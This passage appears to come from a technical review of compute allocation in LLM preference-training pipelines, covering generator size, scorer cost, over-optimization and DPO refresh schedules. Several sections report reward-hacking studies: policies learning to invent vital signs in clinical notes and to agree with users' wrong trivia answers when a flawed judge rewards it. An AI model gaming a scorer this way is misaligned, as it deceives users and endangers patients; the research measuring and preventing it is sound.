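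They repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, matching the two on price because their sizes are not public. Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per output token as Gemini 1.5 Flash, so one Pro solution cost as much as 35 Flash solutions. Training on the Flash data gave 10.9% to 31.6% higher accuracy than training on the Pro data. Five Flash solutions, at a seventh of the price of one Pro solution, still gave gains of 5.7% to 19.1%. But prices include profit margins, so this is evidence more about money than about compute.

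### When no program can check the answers

The case for a small generator weakens when scoring also takes compute. If a reward model with *P*_RM parameters scores every candidate, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{S_{\text{small}}}{S_{\text{large}}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}} + P_{\text{RM}}}{P_{\text{small}} + P_{\text{RM}}}$$

With a 27-billion-parameter reward model, the 9-billion generator gets 15 samples instead of 30 for every 10 from the larger one. If both generators' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the best of 15 is only 0.2 standard deviations higher than the best of 10, so the small generator loses its advantage if its average answer is more than 0.2 standard deviations worse. Counting GPU time instead of FLOPs moves the sample ratio back toward 3, because generation is slower than scoring.

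The results also depend on how solutions are checked. Bansal and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment without the answer key, using either no filter or a language model as judge. Training on data from the larger Gemma model then worked slightly better. With the Gemini models, Flash's data remained better. Without a filter, though, two of the three models did better when trained on five Flash solutions per problem than on 35, which included more wrong solutions.

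They also trained on answers to 5,000 open-ended instructions, with either 35 answers per instruction from Flash or one from Pro. Training on the Flash data again worked better, with a relative gain of 12.8% on IFEval for the 9-billion-parameter model. IFEval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit, not whether people would prefer its answers.

### The policy's own answers and outside answers

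A model often learns more from its own correct answers than from those of a stronger model. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote problems and solutions. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to those problems worked as well as training it on the large models' solutions to twice as many problems. Its own solutions still worked better when training used only one per problem, so variety doesn't explain the whole gain. The base model also assigned them higher probability, which makes them easier to learn without memorizing.

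A stronger model can still be the better source of candidates if the policy rarely succeeds. However, benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well an outside model teaches. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the target benchmarks.

Using outside answers in DPO pairs can make a model less safe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o judge the responses. The table gives the share that received the worst harmfulness rating.

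| Model | GPT-4o's answer chosen, own answer rejected | Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | Best and worst of own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

A reward model chose the pairs in the last two columns, while in the first column GPT-4o's answer was always the preferred one. Comparing the last two columns therefore best isolates the effect of outside answers. The policy's own answers gave a lower rate for all six models, but several of the differences are small for a test of 100 requests. When the researchers trained on general prompts, scores on five standard benchmarks hardly differed between data sources, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would miss the safety problem.

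Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy learns to recognize an answer's source instead of what makes the answer safe. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the policy's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps. In a similar dataset with human-chosen answers, matching the answers' length, formatting or relevance didn't fix the problem, so the cue remains unidentified.

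Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't contrast responses from two sources, so the policy can't learn this shortcut. Outside answers may therefore do less harm there, but Wang and colleagues tested only DPO. A developer who uses outside answers for safety prompts should test the model on harmful requests and do more than search its responses for refusal phrases. Measured by refusal phrases alone, Mistral-7B-v0.3 had an attack success rate of 68% after training on its own answers and 12% after training on the pool, but GPT-4o rated few of its responses as seriously harmful in either case.

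## How much should be spent on scoring, and when does more sampling exploit the scorer?

A better scorer helps more as *n* grows, because the highest score in a large pool is more likely to be a scoring mistake. How much compute to use for scoring depends on how much a better scorer needs compared with generating another candidate.

### What one score costs

The table shows the compute needed to score a 500-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter policy, as a multiple of the compute needed to generate it. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that an operation takes eight times as long when a model generates text as when it reads text.

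| Scorer | FLOPs | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 1 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Reward model, 8 billion | 1 | 0.13 |
| Reward model, 70 billion | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Judge, 8 billion, writing a 50-token grade | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| Four such judges | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning judge, 8 billion, writing 1,000 tokens | 3 | 2.1 |

The amount of text a scorer generates can affect GPU time more than the scorer's size does. The 70-billion-parameter reward model uses about half as much GPU time as the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge. These figures exclude the time spent processing the prompt and any grading instructions.

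*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues that any advice on how to divide compute should also count the compute used to train the reward model. Training a reward model of the policy's size on 100,000 pairs takes 1.2 million *PT*, as much as generating and scoring 300,000 candidates, which is all the sampling in the hypothetical DPO round. Using a public reward model or a prompted judge avoids this training.

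### How often scorers are wrong

Reasoning judges make far fewer mistakes than reward models on hard comparisons. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two answers and estimates how unfamiliar they are. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of answer pairs. The harder set, RM-Bench, includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. They also tried sending DeepSeek-R1 only the pairs on which the reward model was least certain.

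| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench accuracy | Time | RM-Bench accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 107 s | 68.0% | 518 s |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 245 s | 71.6% | 1,113 s |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 609 s | 81.9% | 3,007 s |
| All | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending 43% of the pairs to the judge gave most of its advantage in about half the time. The judge ran on a remote service that handled 200 requests a minute, so the times don't measure how much compute it used.

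The trained policy benefited much less. Xu and colleagues used these scorers in reinforcement learning on about 20,000 preference prompts, with four candidates per prompt. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.31% to 25.40% with the reward model alone, and to 26.45% when the judge decided the least certain 18% of pairs. The evaluation used 805 instructions, so the last gain of about one percentage point could be due to chance.

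Several scorers that take little compute can do better than one judge. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) cleaned four preference datasets in different ways, then trained Llama 3 8B on each version with DPO. One method used a committee of six public reward models and removed a pair if more than half of them disagreed with its label. Another removed a pair if GPT-4o disagreed. A separate reward model gave the committee's policy the higher average score on all four datasets. When GPT-4o compared each policy with one trained on the uncleaned data, the committee's policy did better on three of the four.

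Removing pairs with doubtful labels worked better than reversing the labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after the committee's removals and 3.2 after its reversals. Disagreement within a pipeline is therefore a better reason to drop a pair than to reverse its label.

Extra judges help little if they make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed verdicts from eight judges on tasks with known answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. If half the candidates are correct, 64.7% of accepted answers are correct with one call and 64.1%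 with nine, no matter how many candidates are generated.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. A developer can find out which case applies by having several judges grade a few hundred answers of known quality and counting how often they are wrong together.

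### Why the highest score contains so much error

Suppose a score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Such a scorer picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. On average, half of the winning candidate's lead in score is real and half is error, because quality and error vary equally. In general, the true gain from choosing the best of *n* is

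$$\text{true gain} = \rho \, m_n$$

where *m_n* is the expected best of *n* from the earlier table, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between score and quality, here 0.71. The third column below halves the size of the error, which raises ρ to 0.89 and the pairwise accuracy to 85%. The last column instead keeps the original error and adds a rare exploit. One answer in 100 has a flaw that always earns the top score, and these answers are two standard deviations worse than average.

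| *n* | True quality of the pick (equal to its scoring error) | True quality, error halved | True quality, with 1% exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 2.10 | −0.08 |
| 200 | 1.94 | 2.46 | −1.47 |

Ordinary scoring noise wastes part of the sampling but never makes a larger pool worse. When some candidates exploit the scorer, quality peaks at about 11 candidates and then collapses, because a pool of 200 contains at least one such candidate 87% of the time.

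The table also shows that halving the scorer's error lets five candidates match the quality of nine with the original scorer, and 20 match about 67. If the original scorer is as large as the policy, a developer with five candidates could use a reward model up to 2.6 times that size before using more FLOPs than it takes to generate nine candidates and score them with the original. With 20 candidates, the limit is 5.7 times. A larger reward model may not halve the error, but a developer can test this by measuring its accuracy on pairs of the policy's own answers.

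### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this decline systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters defined true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used them to select answers. As selection became stronger, true quality rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the gain followed

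$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

KL is the divergence from the original policy, which Gao and colleagues calculated with the formula given earlier. They fitted the constants α and β_bon to each reward model; β_bon is unrelated to the β in DPO. They chose the formula containing these constants using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000.

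The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β_bon) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The curve is flat near the peak. If the peak is at *n* = 64, five candidates give 76% of the maximum gain, 16 give 94%, and 200 still give 97%. On this curve, oversampling wastes compute long before it seriously reduces the gain. The exploit example falls much faster because it assumes that any candidate exploiting the scorer always wins.

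Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy made almost no difference to where the peak occurred. Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, *d*(α − β log *d*), and moved the policy much further for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method isn't safe for the other.

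Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one:

$$\text{true gain} \lesssim \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the KL divergence allowed for the policy, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds ln(*pM*), moving the policy further brings no gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it.

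They tested how the number of training comparisons, *M*, affects the result, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best true reward grew roughly with √(ln *M*), though for the smallest reward model, growth with ln *M* fitted about equally well. If the gain is strictly proportional to √(ln *M*), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only 11%. More comparisons also make it safe to use a larger *n*. Best-of-*n* has a KL divergence of about ln *n* − 1, so the theory's upper and lower bounds suggest that the largest useful *n* grows at a rate between √*M* and *M*.

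These curves describe selection, but DPO can move a policy much further than best-of-*n* with the same candidates. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods. But a large *n* may still work with a good public reward model, since the highest-scoring answer worked well as the chosen response in Xiao and colleagues' runs with 400 candidates.

### Finding the scorer's mistakes before training does

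A reward model's average accuracy can hide errors at the top of its ranking, where the chosen answers come from. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the true quality of the answers in the model's top few percent. GPT-4 graded 256 answers to each of 100 prompts for about $199, and developers can reuse those grades to test any number of reward models. A measure based on the single best answer varied too much to be reliable. If quality drops at the very top, a developer can take the chosen answer from slightly lower in the ranking.

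Developers should repeat such tests as the policy improves. In Iyengar's data, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed a fixed score threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one, for 16 of 19 reward models. Resetting the threshold for each generator removed the difference. A pipeline that sets a minimum score for chosen answers may therefore need to raise it in later rounds.

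Checking random answers rarely uncovers a rare exploit. In the example above, a sample of eight contains an exploit only 8% of the time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling for developers who can obtain a few trusted labels. The method calculates the highest probability each answer could reach if training used any reward close to the judge's, then samples answers for labeling in proportion to that maximum. In practice, the developer first trains a policy on the uncorrected judge, then samples from it and keeps improbable answers more often than probable ones.

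The test used notes that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote from doctor-patient conversations. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness and rewarded vital signs such as blood pressure, even invented ones. A stronger model, standing in for a physician, labeled eight notes. Another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions, and the policy then trained with DPO.

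| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After, with labels on ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After, with labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Training on the judge corrected with ordinary samples made the policy worse than no training. Envelope sampling prevented this harm, though training then improved quality by less than 0.01. The method requires an extra training run against the flawed judge, which looks worthwhile wherever a plausible fabrication could pass as a good answer, although no physician checked the notes.

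A second test used trivia questions where the user suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The policy was wrong 3.1% of the time at first. The researchers calculated the exact effect of optimizing it against the judge, without running the optimization, and found that the error rate rose to 37.7%. With 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 labels on envelope samples it fell to 2.1%.

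### Another candidate or another check?

On mathematics, judges that reason before grading, also called generative reward models or generative verifiers, usually improve accuracy less than extra sampling does when the compute budget is small. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at equal compute on MATH problems. One approach generated more solutions and took the most common final answer. The other generated fewer and had a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter verifier check each one up to 32 times. A check could be twice as long as a solution, and so use as much compute as generating two more.

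The verifier needed eight times the compute of majority voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times to beat it by 3.8%. The verifier helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%. In the best allocations, the number of solutions grew with compute *C* as *C*^0.57 and the number of checks per solution as *C*^0.39. With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to generate 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often.

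Majority voting requires final answers that match exactly, so it doesn't work for most preference data. For that data, the alternative to a reasoning judge is usually a reward model. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, again on mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each problem from AIME 2025, a high-school competition.

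| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.9% |
| Highest reward-model score | 60.8% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% |
| Score combined with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% |

The reward model had 1.5 billion parameters and scored only the final write-up, not the reasoning, so scoring added 2% to the compute for generation. One pass of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier added about 155%. At equal compute, the combined method beat the reasoning verifier up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem, enough to generate about 35 solutions. Beyond that, more solutions added little and the reasoning verifier did better.

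Picking the highest score did worse than taking the most common answer because the reward model gave some wrong solutions very high scores. Choosing by agreement among candidates guards against this. The nearest equivalent for open-ended answers is minimum Bayes risk selection, which Wu and colleagues used to build their DPO pairs. It picks the candidate that a judge rates highest using the other candidates as references, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of *n*.

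*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which studies questions about videos, recommends letting a strong verifier answer directly if it does better that way than by choosing among candidates. Checking was worthwhile only when the candidate pool left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the generator and came from a different model family. The equivalent in a preference pipeline is to have the judge write the chosen answers, but the safety problems that Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o's answers are a reason for caution.

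### DMAPO: as much GPU time on scoring as on generating

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports GPU-hours for each stage of a preference pipeline, which few other papers do. Its method, DMAPO, scores candidates carefully and discards nearly all of them. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 generated four candidates for each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B, one each for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness, graded every candidate from 1 to 10. A fourth copy, the critic, looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from each grade.

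A candidate counted as good if all three adjusted grades were at least 7, and as bad if all were at most 4. In both cases, the variance of the grades also had to be below 2.5. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 candidates passed, 951 good and 920 bad. The policy trained on them for one epoch with KTO, a loss that uses individual answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs.

| Stage | Items | A100-hours | Seconds per item | Estimated compute per item | Seconds per *PT* |
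|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 54,236 | 6.4 | 0.42 | 2*PT* | 0.21 |
| Scoring, four calls | 54,236 | 6.8 | 0.45 | 8.8*PT* | 0.05 |
| Training | 1,871 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 6*PT* | 0.19 |

The compute estimates count only the tokens in the answer. Training takes 6*PT* instead of the 8*PT* needed for an ordinary update plus the reference model, because the team used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. The backward pass can therefore skip computing gradients for the frozen weights.

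Scoring required 4.4 times as many operations as generating but took only 1.06 times as long. The GPU therefore performed about four times as many operations per second during scoring, which fits the earlier point that models use a GPU more efficiently when processing input than when generating text. The cost table predicts a ratio of 0.9 for four short judge calls, close to the measured 1.06.

Training was much slower than the FLOP model predicts, with each operation taking nearly as long as in generation. Start-up time probably explains part of this. The team's ordinary KTO run took 3.8 GPU-hours for 20,000 examples, or 0.68 GPU-seconds each. If the KTO and DMAPO runs had the same start-up time and the same time per example, start-up took about 0.27 GPU-hours, nearly half of DMAPO's training time. For very small training sets, a developer should measure start-up time before relying on per-example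 estimates.

Only the full method scored higher than the untrained model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores are averages over four training runs.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.41 |
| Random candidates | 1,871 | 7.10 |
| Selected on helpfulness alone | 1,871 | 7.18 |
| No limit on variance, random subset | 1,871 | 7.20 |
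| Three evaluators, no critic | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Full DMAPO | 1,871 | 7.50 |

The critic removed only 172 examples and could change a grade by at most 0.15, yet it accounts for a surprisingly large share of the lead over random selection: 0.26 of the 0.40 points. That result needs replication before it can justify adding a critic.

Using a single evaluator would have saved about 5.1 GPU-hours. At the measured speeds, that is enough time to generate roughly 34,000 more candidates and grade each one once, or 2.5 more per prompt. Yao and colleagues didn't test this alternative, so the experiment shows that more scoring helped, but not that it helped more than extra sampling would have.

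DMAPO raised accuracy on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions, from 52.7% to 57.3%, compared with 54.9% for DPO on 10,000 existing pairs. With GPT-4o as judge, DMAPO's answers beat those of a SimPO-trained model on 50.4% of 129 held-out prompts and lost on 27.1%. But that SimPO model scored below the untrained model on MT-Bench, and the paper doesn't report a GPT-4o comparison between DMAPO and the untrained model. The SimPO and DPO baselines also learned from existing answers instead of the policy's own, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of filtering from that of on-policy data.

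The mathematics score on MT-Bench fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator penalized long derivations and that the prompts included little mathematics. DPO's score fell further, to 4.70, but each category has only ten questions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, the filter kept a similar share of candidates, but the overall score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

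A larger evaluator didn't help. Replacing Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-70B took about nine times as much compute per grade, and the MT-Bench score was 7.45. The selected examples overlapped with the original set by 71%. Other evaluators and rewritten instructions gave scores of 7.46 to 7.48, so the result doesn't depend on one evaluator's preferences. However, the evaluators could all make the same mistake, and the team couldn't check for this because it had no human grades for the full pool of candidates.

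## How often should fresh candidates be generated?

In DPO, generating new candidates every few dozen updates works about as well as generating them at every update, and both work much better than training on one fixed set of candidates. Refreshing more often doesn't have to take more operations, because a developer can divide the same number of candidates into more batches.

### From one fixed set to new candidates at every update

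Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe a schedule by *s*, the number of updates between refreshes, which copy the policy's current weights to the machines that generate candidates. Offline training never refreshes, online training refreshes after every update (*s* = 1), and semi-online training falls in between. Iterative DPO, an older approach, works in a few large rounds that can each take hundreds of updates.

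The table applies these schedules to the hypothetical DPO round from earlier, with five candidates for each of 60,000 prompts, and assumes 32 pairs per update.

| Schedule | Updates between refreshes | Batches of candidates | Greatest policy lag, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | n/a | 1 | 1,874 |
| Iterative, three rounds | 625 | 3 | 624 |
| Semi-online | 32 | 59 | 31 |
| Semi-online | 10 | 188 | 9 |
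| Online | 1 | 1,875 | 0 |

Every schedule here generates 300,000 candidates and trains on 60,000 pairs, so all of them use the same FLOPs. This assumes each round uses a separate share of the prompts, which *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes as typical. Running three rounds over all 60,000 prompts would take 54 GPU-hours instead of 18.

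GPU time rises when the batches get small. An online schedule needs only 160 answers per update, or 20 per GPU across eight GPUs, while an H100 in the earlier example had room for about 60. The GPUs also have to wait for the longest answer at each update.

Restarting training can take more compute than generating candidates. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a periodic schedule that returns to the initial policy after each refresh and trains on all the data so far. With ten periods, this takes 55 periods' worth of training instead of 10. The paper's method avoids restarting by updating the existing policy and reward model as new data arrives.

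How often to generate candidates can also depend on deadlines. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites queries for a video search service and is retrained every week. The team samples candidates once per training phase and reuses the resulting pairs for many updates because time per cycle is its tightest limit.

### What fresh candidates add

A policy that rarely writes good answers produces few pairs that show what good answers look like. Once training on a first batch has improved the policy, the next batch is more informative. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that a method that samples only from the starting policy can need a number of pairs proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε, while on-policy DPO needs a number proportional to ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and 4.6.

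The proof requires each batch to exceed a minimum size, so its guarantee doesn't apply to refreshing after a very small batch. The minimum is larger if the starting policy rarely samples the kinds of answers that the best policy would give. The proof also assumes that the policies belong to a simple class and that the labels follow the true preferences, so it doesn't cover a scorer with systematic errors.

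Lanchantin and colleagues tested the schedules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training separate models for chat and mathematics. The chat models trained on 1,000 user prompts for up to 1,500 updates, and a reward model picked the best and worst candidates. For the mathematics models, a program checked the answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
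| Before training | 27.3% | 21.3 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3 | 53.7% |
| DPO, *s* = 100 | unstable | unstable | 58.9% |
| DPO, *s* = 10 | 81.6% | 59.4 | 57.2% |
| DPO, *s* = 5 | 78.7% | 60.7 | n/a |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 60.1 | 58.7% |
| Online GRPO | 75.2% | 55.0 | 58.1% |

There is no clear trend from *s* = 10 to *s* = 1, but offline DPO does much worse on chat. The instability at *s* = 100 may come from the small chat prompt set. A pass through its 1,000 prompts takes about 32 updates, so the policy would train on the same candidates three times before a refresh. The mathematics set had more than 250,000 problems.

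Online DPO on chat prompts alone improved chat scores but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompt together raised it to 57.3%, and the chat scores were at least as good as with chat prompts alone.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) found that refreshing candidates every 1,024 prompts, or 32 updates, worked best for instruction following. It reports that sampling at every update was slower and gave worse results, but doesn't give the scores. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no such loss, so the evidence that refreshing too often can worsen results is weak.

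With this interval, online DPO gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 24.96%, against 18.07% for offline DPO. The judge was GPT-4.1, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table. The offline candidates came from an untrained copy of the same model, and both runs used the same reward model, so the main difference was that the offline data went stale during training.

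For GRPO, the online run took more than 12 times as long as the offline run. Nearly all of the extra time probably went to generating and scoring eight candidates per prompt, because the offline run started from an existing dataset. The earlier compute estimates also give a ratio of about 12. A synthetic pipeline has to generate its candidates under any schedule, so switching from offline to semi-online training would increase its total run time by much less than a factor of 12.

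### A refresh usually changes the reference model too

Iterative DPO normally replaces the reference model with the latest policy at each round, so some of the benefit credited to fresh data may come from this replacement.

*Humanline* tests this by keeping the old candidates and updating only the reference. After each policy update, the reference becomes the policy from just before that update. For each token, the method also keeps the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's between 0.22 and 4.48. With both changes, offline DPO reached 24.82%, almost the same as online DPO. Updating the reference accounted for most of the gain, but the limit on the ratio was needed to close the gap completely.

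How well the method works depends on the data. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, online DPO reached 66.49%. The modified offline version reached 67.45% with answers from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but only 56.27% with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh recommend checking how probable the existing answers are under the starting model, since improbable ones gave worse results.

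On mathematics with checkable answers, GRPO sampled 64 times as much data once every 64 updates. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way performed significantly worse than one trained with sampling at every update, and the same two changes eliminated the performance drop. In that setting, however, updating the reference at every step made training collapse, while updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked.

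The choice of reference model also matters in iterative DPO. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% against GPT-4.1-nano in the second round, then fell to 23.4% in the third. Using a plain average of the earlier models as the reference gave 31.6% in the third round, and an average with learned weights gave 38.8%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that offline DPO often learns directly from existing labels, while iterative DPO first trains a separate preference model on those labels and uses it to judge new answers. In experiments on models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the separate model was more accurate on generated answers than the preferences implicit in the DPO policy.

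They then labeled the existing pairs with the separate model's probabilities. This performed comparably to iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%. A synthetic pipeline already has a separate scorer however often it generates fresh candidates, so it can't gain this advantage by generating them more often.

### Results by round

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round used existing answers from a public dataset, and the next two used pairs of fresh answers scored by a 34-billion-parameter reward model.

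| Stage | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7% | 72.0% |
| Round 1 | 29.4% | 73.7% |
| Round 2 | 42.1% | 66.4% |
| Round 3 | 50.5% | 65.8% |
| Round 3, best of 8 | 58.7% | n/a |
| Round 3, best of 64 | 61.6% | n/a |

The largest gain came in the second round, when training first used the policy's own answers. Training for more epochs on the first dataset brought no significant gain, so longer training alone doesn't explain the later improvement.

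Best-of-8 sampling at serving time then added 8.2 points, and going from 8 to 64 samples added another 2.9. The reward model that labeled the training pairs also selected these answers. It could evidently still pick out better answers after three rounds, so the policy hadn't yet learned everything it could from the reward model's labels.

In 2024, the third-round model was the first open model to match the GPT-4 version used as the benchmark's baseline. Newer models have since passed these scores, including the 83.1% that Lanchantin and colleagues reached with an 8-billion-parameter model.

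The rounds needed a length penalty. Without one, answers grew to about three times the length of GPT-4's by the third round, and the raw win rate was 57.6%, 12 points above the length-controlled rate. The penalty takes the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's, in tokens, multiplies it by 0.02, and adds the result to the bracket in the DPO loss. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the bracket starts at 2 instead of 0, which cuts the pair's initial weight in training from 0.5 to 0.12. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the initial weight rises to 0.88.

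Other benchmarks improved less. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 20.7 after three rounds, below the 22.1 from ordinary DPO on the first dataset alone. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues described at the start, a second round added only 0.3 points. Developers should therefore measure the gain from one extra round before running several.

### When existing answers work better

A weak policy may learn more from other models' answers than from its own. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds. Each round used either existing answers from UltraFeedback or fresh answers from the policy. The same preference model labeled both kinds of answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

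| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 did best with its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr, which had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, did best with existing answers first and its own afterwards. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, always scored so low that the differences between its scores mean little.

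Sun and colleagues suggest that a policy first needs varied answers, to learn what the scorer prefers, and later needs high-quality ones. Zephyr's results support this. Training it on answers from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the UltraFeedback answers, added 5.4 points at the start but 8.6 after a round on the existing data.

They also propose a simple test. For each prompt, the preference model compares two of the policy's answers with two existing ones. If the policy's answers win more than half the comparisons, the next round should use fresh candidates. Before training, the share was 62% for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's written formula gives the opposite share, but only this reading fits its algorithm and results.)

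The test gave the wrong result for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. The share was 58%, but existing answers still helped more. The test is still worth trying, because generating two answers for each of 300 prompts takes under two GPU-minutes at the speeds assumed earlier. It measures only quality as rated by the scorer, though, and outside answers made models less safe in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

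### Dividing a budget across rounds

With a fixed amount of training, each extra refresh leaves less data for every stage. *PolicyLong* (2026) measured the effect of adding stages when training a 3-billion-parameter model to handle long texts, a task that doesn't use preference data. Going from one stage to two at the same token budget raised the benchmark average by 1.18 points. Scores kept rising up to four stages, but a fifth didn't help.

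The stages don't have to be the same size. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, studied how to divide a budget across rounds of supervised training on filtered answers. In their cost model, round *t* generates *N_t* answers and trains on the *n_t* that pass the filter, so the total cost is

$$C = \sum_t \left(c_g N_t + c_t n_t\right)$$

where *c_g* is the cost of generating an answer and *c_t* the cost of training on one.

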